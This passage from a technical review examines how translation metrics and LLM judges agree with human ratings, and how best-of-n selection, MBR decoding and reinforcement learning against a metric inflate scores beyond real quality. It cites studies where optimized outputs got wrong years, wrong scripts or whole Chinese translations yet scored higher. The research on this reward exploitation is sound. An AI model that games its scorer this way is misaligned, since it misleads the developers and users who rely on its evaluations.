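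Averaging reduces the scorer's error only if positive and negative errors cancel, and they don't cancel when the scorer has selected the outputs. Suppose one system starts generating 16 candidates per input and keeping the one with the highest score. Its average score rises by 9.5 points, but its quality rises by only 1.3. The other 8.2 points are error with a consistent sign, so a larger test set would not remove them. A rival that doesn't use the scorer and is 3 points better than the original system is still ahead by 1.7 points, but the scorer rates it 6.5 points behind, even though this scorer had a system-level correlation of 0.97.

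Group Relative Policy Optimization also depends on the scorer's segment-level preferences. Training can succeed even if they are only slightly better than chance, because correct preferences add up over many updates, although consistent errors add up too.

A low segment-level correlation can be partly due to error in the human ratings. If raters in the example had an error of 3 points per segment, the measured segment-level correlation would fall from 0.37 to 0.21, but the system-level correlation would fall only from 0.97 to 0.96. Real raters can disagree much more than that. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. On pairs of translations of the same text, the average annotator agreed with an expert-revised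 standard only 54.7% of the time.

Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, reached 59.9% on the same pairs. When it scored each translation ten times, the standard deviation was 3.3 points, and the team concludes that its scores are much more consistent than human ones. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a judge could overrate the same phrase on every run.

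### The choice of systems

Correlation depends on how much quality varies among the systems tested, so the same scorer can look better on one set of systems than on another. If the systems in the worked example differed by 0.2 points instead of 1, the system-level correlation would be 0.62 with the same scorer. Differences in translation quality between systems may be getting similarly small in the major languages. *North Small Translate* (2026), on a translation model from Cohere, reports human ratings of one strong system on two WMT test sets and finds the 2024 set nearly solved for high-resource languages. The developers argue that when real errors are this rare, differences in XCOMET scores depend more on which wording the scorer favors.

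The choice of systems also affects which kind of quality the validation favors. Shayegh and colleagues split the errors marked by MQM annotators into adequacy errors, which affect meaning, and fluency errors, which affect the language itself. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency. The combined MQM score, the standard against which metrics are judged, agreed with the adequacy ranking on 96% of pairs and with the fluency ranking on 76%, partly because the systems in the contests happened to differ more in adequacy. When the researchers replaced them with synthetic systems that differed mainly in fluency, the combined score agreed with fluency on 82% of pairs and with adequacy on 62%, using the same annotations and penalties.

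So a metric can do well in validation while judging fluency poorly, as long as the test systems are all about equally fluent. That is harmless if future systems are equally fluent too. But a model trained against the metric may be less fluent, because it can sacrifice fluency to score higher on adequacy.

### What the 2025 evaluation task found

WMT tests scorers as well as translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 scorers and 16 language pairs, with output from about 20 translation systems per pair. Human raters used ESA for 14 of the pairs and MQM for the other two. The organizers chose source texts for their difficulty and used paragraph-length segments.

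Some of the scorers need an introduction. YiSi-1 compares a translation with the reference by the meanings of their words, as a language model represents them. TASER has OpenAI's reasoning model o3 evaluate the translation. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 took part as plain judges with a simple prompt and no reference. Two "sentinel" scorers deliberately lack information they would need: one reads only the source text and the other only the translation. If a sentinel does well, something is wrong with the test. These are averages over the 14 pairs with references:

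| Scorer | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy with tie calibration) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

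Large language models agreed best with human judgment at system level. At segment level, the best scorers were YiSi-1 and chrF, which compare the translation with a reference. Trained metrics had outperformed both in earlier years. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest harder texts, fewer, longer segments and a wider range of languages as possible causes.

The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score, so it predicts only ties, and its segment-level result of 0.193 must be the share of pairs that the raters tied. A scorer that assigned untied scores at random would order half of the remaining pairs correctly, for a result of about 0.40. The best scorer in the table is only 0.16 above that. Claude 4 ranks systems very well but falls below 0.40 at segment level, probably because it gives many translations the same round number. Tie calibration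 can create ties but can't break them, so two translations with the same score count as a mistake if the raters preferred one of them.

CometKiwi's figures are more worrying, because developers often use it as a reward. At system level it barely beat the sentinel that never sees the translation, and at both levels it lost to the sentinel that sees only the translation. A scorer that reads only the translation can't check its meaning against the source, so it must be using features of the text that tend to accompany quality. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, had already found this problem in scorers for summaries and dialogue. Those scorers' agreement with human ratings may have come largely from features such as length, perplexity (how predictable the text is to a language model) and word overlap with the input.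 The scorers made many errors in ranking the best summarization systems of the time, which rephrased the input more and copied less of it. Designing a metric to avoid the spurious features reduced these errors.

Only good reference translations helped metrics at WMT25. YiSi-1's system-level agreement with human judgment was 0.163 lower in language pairs where raters had ranked the reference below many machine translations than in pairs where they had ranked it first.

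Some translations in the contest were useless, for instance because they were in the wrong language or, for Serbian, in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether scorers could identify the translations that a human rater had given fewer than 10 points out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a scorer finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, a second human rater scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and chrF 17%, even though the researchers set each scorer's threshold with hindsight. A reward based on COMET-22 might therefore do little to discourage a model from writing Serbian in the wrong script.

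### Agreement after removing tuned systems

Some developers in the contest had tuned their translation systems to automatic metrics, for example by using one as a reward. Lavie and colleagues suspected that this had lowered those metrics' agreement with human raters. They recalculated the agreement using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. Agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22 and from 0.711 to 0.756 for MetricX-25. It hardly changed for scorers that few people optimize for, going from 0.789 to 0.786 for chrF and from 0.849 to 0.840 for GPT-4.1.

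Selection by the scorer should have this effect, though its size is uncertain. Removing systems also changes how much the remaining ones differ, which alone can change the figures. Command R7B, a small language model unlikely to be used as a reward for translation, lost 0.090, and UvA-MT, whose makers had also entered it in the contest as a translator, lost 0.091. Still, nearly all the COMET-like scorers improved together, which a random change in the set of systems would not easily explain. CometKiwi rose only from 0.526 to 0.551, so tuned systems can't be the main reason for its poor result. The organizers advise developers not to evaluate versions of a system with any metric involved in its training.

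### From score differences to human preferences

Developers also want to know how large a difference in score must be for people to notice it. To find out, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, measured how often human raters agree with a metric about which of two systems is better at a given score difference. They found this more stable than statistical significance, which depends on the size of the test set.

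Lavie and colleagues estimated similar thresholds from the 2025 data. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the human scores differed significantly, then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant human difference for each difference in metric score. The probability reaches 80% at a difference of 3.0 points of BLEU, 2.8 of chrF or 0.017 of COMET-22. They also calculated that a COMET-22 difference of just 0.0041 has an 80% chance of being statistically significant on the metric itself, which is about a quarter of the difference needed for the same chance of a significant difference in human scores.

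TranslateGemma's COMET-22 gain of 1.3 points on a 100-point scale is 0.013 on a scale of 0 to 1. That is well above the threshold for statistical significance but below the threshold for human raters. The comparison is rough because the thresholds are based on pooled data from 14 language pairs, while Google's average covers a different set.

These thresholds assume that the systems were not optimized with the metric. In the worked example, a difference of 9.5 points between two independently built systems would correspond to about 9 points of quality, and human raters would almost certainly notice it. The same difference produced by best-of-16 selection corresponds to only 1.3 points of quality. A developer who applies the thresholds to a tuned system's gain will therefore be too confident, and more so the more the system has been tuned.

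### The 2026 evaluation task

For 2026, WMT switched to contrastive ESA for human ratings and to machine translations as references, either post-edited by people or selected by an automatic process (WMT, 2026). It also named eight priority language pairs, including English to Northern Sámi and Czech to Vietnamese, for entrants who couldn't cover all 21.

The segment-level measure is new as well. Pairwise Difference Pearson, from DiIanni and Deutsch, in *Don’t Sweat the Small Stuff*, is the correlation between two sets of differences:

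$$\text{PDP} = \text{corr}\left(m_{is} - m_{js},\; h_{is} - h_{js}\right)$$

Here *i* and *j* are two translations of source text *s*, and the correlation covers all such pairs. The subtraction cancels out the difficulty of the source, so predicting which texts are hard doesn't raise a scorer's correlation. Large differences affect the correlation more than small ones, and a tie lowers it only a little if the raters saw only a slight difference.

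*Hy-MT3* reproduces the official results for the eight priority pairs. Language models now lead at both levels. Gemini 3.6 Flash, with a simple prompt and no reference, had a segment-level PDP of 0.736 and a system-level SPA of 0.924, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same. COMET-22 had 0.610 and 0.862, XCOMET 0.540 and 0.822, and CometKiwi 0.426 and 0.724. The metric chrF had a PDP of 0.601, and its SPA of 0.890 is still enough to rank most systems correctly.

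It's hard to say how much of the language models' advance at segment level is real. The models are newer, but the measure also favors round scores, and references derived from machine translation may have lowered the results of scorers that rely on them. One entry suggests that the model matters a lot. A version of GEMBA running on the older Llama 3.3 70B had a PDP of only 0.510, well below chrF's, with the same raters and measure.

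Tencent validated TransRubric on this data too, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the underlying model, and got a PDP of 0.744, slightly above Gemini alone. But the scores that *Hy-MT3* reports for Tencent's translation models come from TransRubric running on two other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. The WMT result therefore supports the method more than it supports the two models that produced those scores. Tencent also wanted the method to guide the development of its own models, and validation on other people's systems doesn't test that use.

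### Judges with good correlations and poor choices

Outside translation, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) directly measured how well a judge's overall agreement predicts how useful it is for choosing among answers. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, three from the 70-billion-parameter version and one from the 405-billion. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the top-scoring answer was selected, with ties broken at random. Quality was measured by reference scores released with the answers, which Landesberg accepts as given but describes as a proxy.

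The main result is the recovery rate, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many teams would accept. The judge's recovery rate was 21%, and it picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for chance.

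Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and these differences made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The judge's scores tracked these differences, but that doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt, for which the correlation was 0.27.

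The normal model predicts roughly this outcome. Keeping the best of *n* by score raises quality by *c*ₙ × sd(*Q*) × *r*, where sd is the standard deviation and *r* is the within-prompt correlation. A perfect judge would raise it by *c*ₙ × sd(*Q*), so the recovery rate should simply equal *r*. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on about 500 prompts fits this well:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
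|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is always within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation. The overall correlation is always higher, and it reverses the within-prompt ranking of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini.

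Ties were part of the problem in the main test. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of comparisons between answers ended in a tie. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Some of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflates both recovery figures. The improvement didn't carry over to a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, where comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Rescaling the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers.

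Adding the deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%. This is the same outlier effect at the level of single answers. The judge was no better at distinguishing the four serious candidates, which are the ones a developer would choose between.

All these tests mix answers from different models or instructions, whereas in training the candidates usually come from one model and are more alike. Landesberg tested candidates from one model in a pilot with 24 prompts, using GPT-5.2's scores as the standard. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main test, but the judge picked the best of four answers only 27.4% of the time and recovery was 2.2%. These figures are imprecise because there were so few prompts, and nobody trained a model on the judge's scores.

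## Experiments that select outputs with one scorer and grade them with others

The simplest way to study the effects of optimizing against a scorer is to keep the model fixed and change only how its outputs are selected. The model writes a list of translations for each source text, one scorer picks from the list, and other scorers or human raters grade the picks. When two scorers choose from the same list, any difference between their picks comes from the scorers. Training experiments are harder to interpret because two training runs can also differ in settings, data or random variation.

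### Choosing from a list

The cheaper way to choose is reranking by quality estimation, which is best-of-*n* selection with a reference-free scorer such as CometKiwi.

In MBR decoding, each candidate's score is its average rating with the other candidates as references:

$$\text{score}(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} u(x, y_i, y_j)$$

Here *x* is the source, *yᵢ* is the candidate, *yⱼ* takes the place of the reference, and *u* is the scorer. Suppose the source says a singer left a band in 1970, and the model writes "She left the band in 1970", "She quit the group in 1970" and "She left the group in 1980". An accurate scorer might rate the first two at 0.80 against each other, the first and third at 0.70, and the second and third at 0.75. The candidates' averages are then 0.75, 0.775 and 0.725, so the second wins. A scorer that is barely sensitive to years might raise the two ratings that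 involve the third candidate to 0.85 and 0.90. The third then wins with an average of 0.875, even though it is the only one with the wrong year.

With 128 candidates, reranking takes 128 ratings per source text and MBR decoding takes 16,256. The extra ratings give some protection against candidates unrelated to the source, because these rarely resemble the others and so get a low average. Reranking relies only on the scorer's judgment of each candidate to exclude them.

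### MetricX as selector

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each source text in 14 language pairs. Many different scorers took turns selecting from these lists, and the researchers graded each set of picks with all the scorers. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes its most probable next word at every step. These are the results when MetricX made the selection:

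| | MetricX (error) | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| Selection by MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 50.3 |

The MetricX error fell by 58% without any change to the model, more than twice the proportional drop that Google reported for TranslateGemma. XCOMET, which was not used for selection, also showed a clear gain. A developer who followed the usual advice to train on one learned scorer and report another would have announced an improvement.

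Human raters then used MQM to score translations in six of the language pairs, and they did not find translations selected by a single scorer better than those from greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues conclude that learned scorers overestimate the quality of selected translations, even when a different learned scorer made the selection.

Selecting outputs with an ensemble of scorers beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation. Each scorer ranks all the candidates for a source text, and the system keeps the candidate with the best average rank. Using ranks gives scorers with different scales equal weight and limits how much one extremely high score can help a bad candidate.

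The normal model suggests why an ensemble helps. In the earlier example, keeping the best of 16 candidates with one scorer raised quality by 0.88. Averaging four such scorers with independent errors cuts the error variance from 3 to 0.75 and raises the gain in quality to 1.34. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the gain is only 1.04, because averaging can't remove an error that all four scorers make. Scorers in the ensemble also can't serve as separate graders of the result, so the more of them help select outputs, the more the evaluation depends on people.

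### Human evaluations that favored selection

Earlier results were more favorable to single scorers. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a translation model with 375 million parameters and applied MBR decoding with several scorers, including two versions of BLEURT. Their baseline was beam search, which follows several of the most probable partial translations at once to find a highly probable whole. Professional translators rated the outputs with MQM. From English to German they found:

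| | BLEURT v0.2 | chrF | Human error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 75.6 | 60.9 | 0.388 |
| Beam search | 71.6 | 62.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 77.1 | 60.0 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 79.0 | 57.7 | 1.661 |
| MBR with chrF | 71.4 | 64.1 | 2.139 |

Selecting translations with BLEURT reduced the error score from human raters by about a fifth, a statistically significant improvement. But BLEURT v0.2 overrated the translations it selected. It scored them above the human translation, while the raters gave them more than four times as many penalty points as they gave it. Each version of BLEURT also scored its own selections above the other version's, so neither version's scores are a neutral measure of which one selects better.

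Pombal and colleagues cite three other papers in which human raters preferred translations chosen with a metric. One of those papers tested both reranking and MBR decoding on four datasets.

The most recent human evaluation comes from Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They reranked up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes with CometKiwi. Four bilingual annotators scored 50 English–Japanese segments per model size with ESA:

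| Parameters | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Fifty segments is a small sample. With one translation per segment, the 7-billion model even scored slightly below the 3-billion one, so the gains of five or six points for the largest models are uncertain. The gains for the small models are too big to dismiss as sampling noise.

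The gains are still smaller than the learned scores suggest. For English to Chinese, XCOMET gave the smallest model 77.7 with 1,024 candidates, slightly more than the 77.3 it gave the largest model with one candidate. When human raters made the same comparison on Japanese translations, they scored the smallest model seven points below the largest. Because the languages differ, this is only a rough check, but it fits the pattern in the BLEURT experiment.

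### Why the human results differ

The choice of baseline is part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues compared the best of 1,024 samples with a single random sample, while the Gemini experiment compared the best of 128 with a greedy translation. A random sample is usually worse than a greedy translation, because the model sometimes draws an unlikely word and then has to continue from it. A scorer in the Gemini experiment could therefore pick much better than chance and still do no better than the baseline.

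The strength of the model matters too. A small model's list mixes decent translations with terrible ones, and even a crude scorer can tell those apart. A strong model's candidates differ less in quality, so more of the difference in score is error. The shrinking gains in the Qwen experiment fit this explanation, as does the German–English half of the BLEURT experiment. There, beam search's human error score was already low at 0.345, and selection by BLEURT v0.2 lowered it to 0.272, which was not a significant improvement. Gemini 1.0 Pro was probably closer to the strong models in this respect.

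But weaker models don't always gain more. When Freitag and colleagues repeated their test with a model of 93 million parameters, BLEURT rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, while the human rating on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. MBR decoding needs a decent list of candidates because it both picks its output from the list and uses the list as references. The sampling method may also have mattered. Freitag and colleagues sampled from the model's full vocabulary, whereas Tan and colleagues excluded the least probable words at each step, which keeps much nonsense out of the list.

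Reranking the 1,000 samples from the larger model went wrong as well. Freitag and colleagues used two versions of COMET-QE, from 2020 and 2021, and professional translators rated both sets of picks below beam search:

| | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | BLEURT v0.2 | Human rating (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| Reranked by COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 39.8 | 4.05 |
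| Reranked by COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 63.1 | 3.44 |

Some of the picks had little or no connection with the source. Yet each version of COMET-QE scored the other's picks higher than beam search output, so a developer who selected with one and checked with the other would have mistaken a decline for an improvement. BLEURT, which compares the output with a human reference, detected the failure in both cases but ranked the two sets of picks in the wrong order.

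### When chrF falls

In the Gemini experiment, chrF, an independent scorer, fell by seven points, but this drop is not reliable evidence that the gain was false. In the BLEURT experiment, chrF fell by almost five points while human raters found the translations better. Selecting by chrF instead raised chrF but made the human error score slightly worse. The translations selected by BLEURT were much less probable under the translation model than beam search output, and unusual wording is less likely to match a reference even when it is correct.

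The formula for a held-out scorer's gain implies that if the scorer's errors are negatively correlated with the selecting scorer's, it understates the real gain and can even show a loss. chrF is therefore biased toward understating gains from selection by a learned scorer, which is safer than overstating them. A rise in chrF is fairly strong evidence of a real gain, but a fall is weak evidence of harm.

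The choice of baseline probably contributes to the fall too. Greedy decoding and beam search give the most predictable wording, and a sampled translation overlaps somewhat less with the reference even before any selection by a scorer. In the Qwen experiment, the baseline was itself a sample, and chrF++ did not fall. From English to Chinese, it rose slightly for every model size reported, from 26.3 to 27.4 for the smallest.

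### A third of the segments

Pombal and colleagues looked at individual segments to find out where scorers disagree. They drew 20 candidates per source from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, and applied MBR decoding in both directions between English and German and between English and Chinese. These are the results from English to Chinese:

| | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | MetricX (error) | chrF |
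|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| Selection by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| Selection by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

By the conversion in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, a COMET gain of this size between ordinary systems would mean that human raters agree with COMET more than 90% of the time. BLEURT fell slightly, however, which was an exception. Selecting with COMET raised BLEURT in the other three directions and left it level from English to Chinese with 50 candidates or a 70-billion-parameter model. Selecting with either scorer usually raises the other's score, but it lowered chrF in all four directions.

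To isolate the effect of selection, Pombal and colleagues compared two ways of improving on the 7-billion-parameter model's greedy translations. When they switched to the 70-billion-parameter model, which involves no scorer, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. When they instead selected translations with COMET, the two metrics moved in the same direction on about 63% of segments, and on roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also raised COMET too much relative to chrF, though by less.

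The average gain therefore combines a majority of segments on which the scorers agree about the direction of change with a sizable minority on which they disagree. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that chrF may be biased against the selected translations, so its disagreement alone doesn't show that the COMET gain is false. They also checked COMET against human English–Chinese ratings from the 2024 WMT contest, which a Tower system that used COMET for selection had entered. Automatic metrics ranked the system first in every language pair, but human raters didn't rank it first in all of them. Judged against human scores, the system's COMET scores were too high compared with GPT-4's. This comparison is less controlled than the others because Tower and GPT-4 are different models.

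Switching to another learned scorer did not help with the contest data. On pairs of systems that included the Tower entry, COMET's soft pairwise accuracy was 0.828, compared with 0.822 for MetricX and 0.820 for XCOMET. chrF reached only 0.596, so a scorer less closely related to COMET was not automatically a better judge. The researchers developed MintAdjust to correct the distortions they had found on individual segments. It adjusts the selecting scorer's ratings using several other scorers.

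They also tried using Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, two language models trained for evaluation, to select Chinese-to-English translations. Each model rated its own picks well above the greedy decoding output and the other model's picks slightly above it. COMET and chrF scores fell with both selectors.

### Wrong years, wrong names and the wrong language

Selection can also reveal which errors a scorer misses. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) sampled 100 translations per sentence between German and English, selected among them with different scorers, and read the results. The wrong year in the band example comes from one of these outputs, where the translation selected with COMET had 1980 instead of 1970. In another, the surname of Algeria's president, Tebboune, became "Tebboene".

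They then counted such errors. With BLEU or chrF++ as the selector, about 4.5% of the numbers in the source or the translation were genuine mismatches, compared with 7.2% for a version of COMET trained on direct assessment and 16.6% for a newer one trained on MQM scores. Selection by COMET also did worse on personal names. From English to German, the F1 score for matching the names in the reference was 70 for beam search, 62 for selection by chrF++, and 54 and 53 for the two versions of COMET.

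A test in the 2021 WMT evaluation did not reveal this weakness. COMET mostly scored a correct translation above one in which the organizers had swapped a number, but that test only compared good translations with damaged ones. In a real list nearly every candidate has some flaw, so the ranking depends on how heavily the scorer penalizes a wrong number compared with a clumsy phrase. Beam search also produces few wrong numbers, so a scorer can give them too little weight and still agree well with human raters on ordinary output.

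Some of the errors may come from MBR decoding, since COMET did not learn to compare a translation with other samples. When Amrhein and Sennrich selected translations by comparing them with human references instead, the gap between COMET and the older metrics narrowed but did not close. Retraining COMET on synthetic examples of such errors only partly fixed the problem. The F1 score for numbers in English-to-German translation rose from 89.1 to 90.2, still well below the 95.7 for beam search.

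Tan and colleagues found a worse failure when translating from English into Icelandic, a language that Qwen2.5 handles poorly. In one example, CometKiwi gave 0.30 to a single sampled translation, 0.41 to the best of 256, and 0.80 to the best of 1,024, which was almost entirely in Chinese. Scores from the other learned scorers, which used reference translations, also rose steadily with the number of candidates, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. The Chinese output is an example of the rare, overrated output in the theoretical example, and anyone reading it could confirm that the fall in chrF++ reflected worse translation.

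### From selection to training

Pombal and colleagues came closest to testing training in their experiment on filtering training data. They trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or because CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX scored them highest. The results were milder than with MBR decoding. The model trained on CometKiwi's choices beat the random baseline on all nine scorers, including chrF and BLEU, in all four translation directions. Those two tend to fall when a learned scorer picks the outputs, so their rise suggests that the improvement was real, although no human raters checked it.

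From English to Chinese, each of the three learned scorers gave its highest score to the model trained on its own choices. This pattern mostly disappears in the other translation directions. Into English, the model trained on CometKiwi's choices came first on every scorer, and from English to German it came first on all but one. Also from English to German, training on XCOMET's choices raised the reference-based XCOMET score from 62.3 to 64.9, while COMET fell by four points and chrF by eleven. A developer who looked only at XCOMET would have chosen that model over the random baseline.

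Filtering puts limited pressure on a scorer because the scorer rates existing text, never the trained model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning rates those attempts repeatedly, and selection experiments can overstate or understate its effects. Selection can favor a candidate just because the scorer happened to rate one odd sentence too highly. A model can't learn to exploit such one-off errors because they don't recur predictably, so selection may exaggerate the inflation that training would cause. But selection can only reach translations that the original model already writes occasionally, whereas training can make the model regularly produce translations it almost never wrote before.

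A comparison by Tan and colleagues suggests how much this second difference can matter. They reproduced *MT-R1-Zero* with Qwen2.5 models, using a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward, and compared the result with reranking by the ordinary version. In English-to-Chinese translation, choosing the best of 1,024 candidates raised the 3-billion-parameter model's BLEU score from 30.4 to 31.7 and its XCOMET score from 70.9 to 77.7. Reinforcement learning lowered BLEU to 22.9 and XCOMET to 69.8. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training raised XCOMET from 73.6 to 78.0, almost as much as selection did, but BLEU again fell by more than seven points, whereas selection barely changed it. The comparison isn't exact because the two scorers differ, but the trained models' translations were clearly much further from the reference wording than those selected from the original models' outputs.

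## Experiments that train on a metric and ask human raters

Training can make a model produce outputs that selection would rarely find, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model writes a certain kind of bad translation once in a million attempts, and a scorer rates it above everything else. Selecting the highest-scored of 1,024 candidates would return such a translation about 0.1% of the time. But if each training update raises the odds of such a translation by a tenth, 145 updates multiply them by a million, and the model then writes one about half the time. The model doesn't have to produce each bad translation during training for it to become more likely. All its outputs depend on the same weights, so an update that favors a phrase in one sentence can make the phrase more likely in others.

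### From a score to a change in the model

In policy-gradient training, the model writes a translation *y* of a source *x*, the scorer returns *M*(*x*, *y*), and the model's weights θ move a small step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, M(x, y) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient points toward weights that make *y* more probable, and α sets the size of the step. If scores run from 0 to 1, this rule reinforces every translation the model writes, so researchers usually subtract a baseline from the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization uses the group's average score, and older methods often use an average of recent scores. Any metric can serve as the reward, because training uses only the number it returns.

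Preference training uses the score only to label the better of two translations. Developers often collect the pairs once, before training starts, so the scorer evaluates only translations from the original model or other systems. In policy-gradient training, the scorer keeps evaluating new outputs as the model changes, including kinds of output that nobody considered when validating the scorer.

### Early results with BLEU and ROUGE

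The first experiments used formulas as rewards, and their models were far weaker than today's. But in some of them, people rated the same system before and after training, a comparison that many later papers leave out.

Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained their model on human translations and then refined it with reinforcement learning. The reward was GLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to single sentences. It counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with the reference, and takes the lower of precision and recall. For English to French, the team combined eight refined models and had people rate 500 translations from 0 to 6:

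| | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 but didn't raise the human rating. The team suggested that this might be because the sample was small, the BLEU gain was too small for people to notice, or BLEU doesn't match what people value. Moving from the phrase-based to the neural system had raised the rating by 0.59 points and BLEU by 3.35. At roughly that rate, the later BLEU gain would have raised the rating by about 0.14, and 500 sentences might be too few to reliably detect a difference of that size. The result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning did nothing for quality, but it was enough for Google to leave the method out of its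 experiments on production data.

In summarization the damage was plain to see. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a news summarizer in three ways: on human summaries, on ROUGE-L as a reward, and on a weighted mix of the two objectives. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that a summary shares with the reference. Five raters per summary then scored 100 summaries from each model from 1 to 10:

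| Training | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 35.49 | 14.81 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 15.75 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 15.82 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-L and by far the worst readability. Its summaries tended to end in fragments. One about a Formula 1 race contained the sentences "Lewis Hamilton has" and "To lead 2,000 laps", but it scored higher on ROUGE than the other two models' summaries of the same article. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs and was not the reward, also rose, so a developer who used it as a held-out check would have seen an improvement.

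The mixed objective produced a real but modest gain in human ratings and less than half of the ROUGE-L gain. Learning from human summaries kept the text fluent while the reward improved its content. Wu and colleagues had also mixed in ordinary training, but their raters saw no improvement, so mixing doesn't guarantee one.

Human evaluations from the following year are less informative. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) added learned rewards for covering the important points and for following logically from the reference. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from another team's model. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) reports a similar result against the same model. These results don't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because the two models in each comparison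 also differed in other ways.

### Whether the reward caused the gain

A training score can also rise for a reason unrelated to what the scorer rewards. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English model with a BLEU-based reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They suspected that such gains come in large part from a "peakiness effect", in which the model becomes more confident in the words it already preferred.

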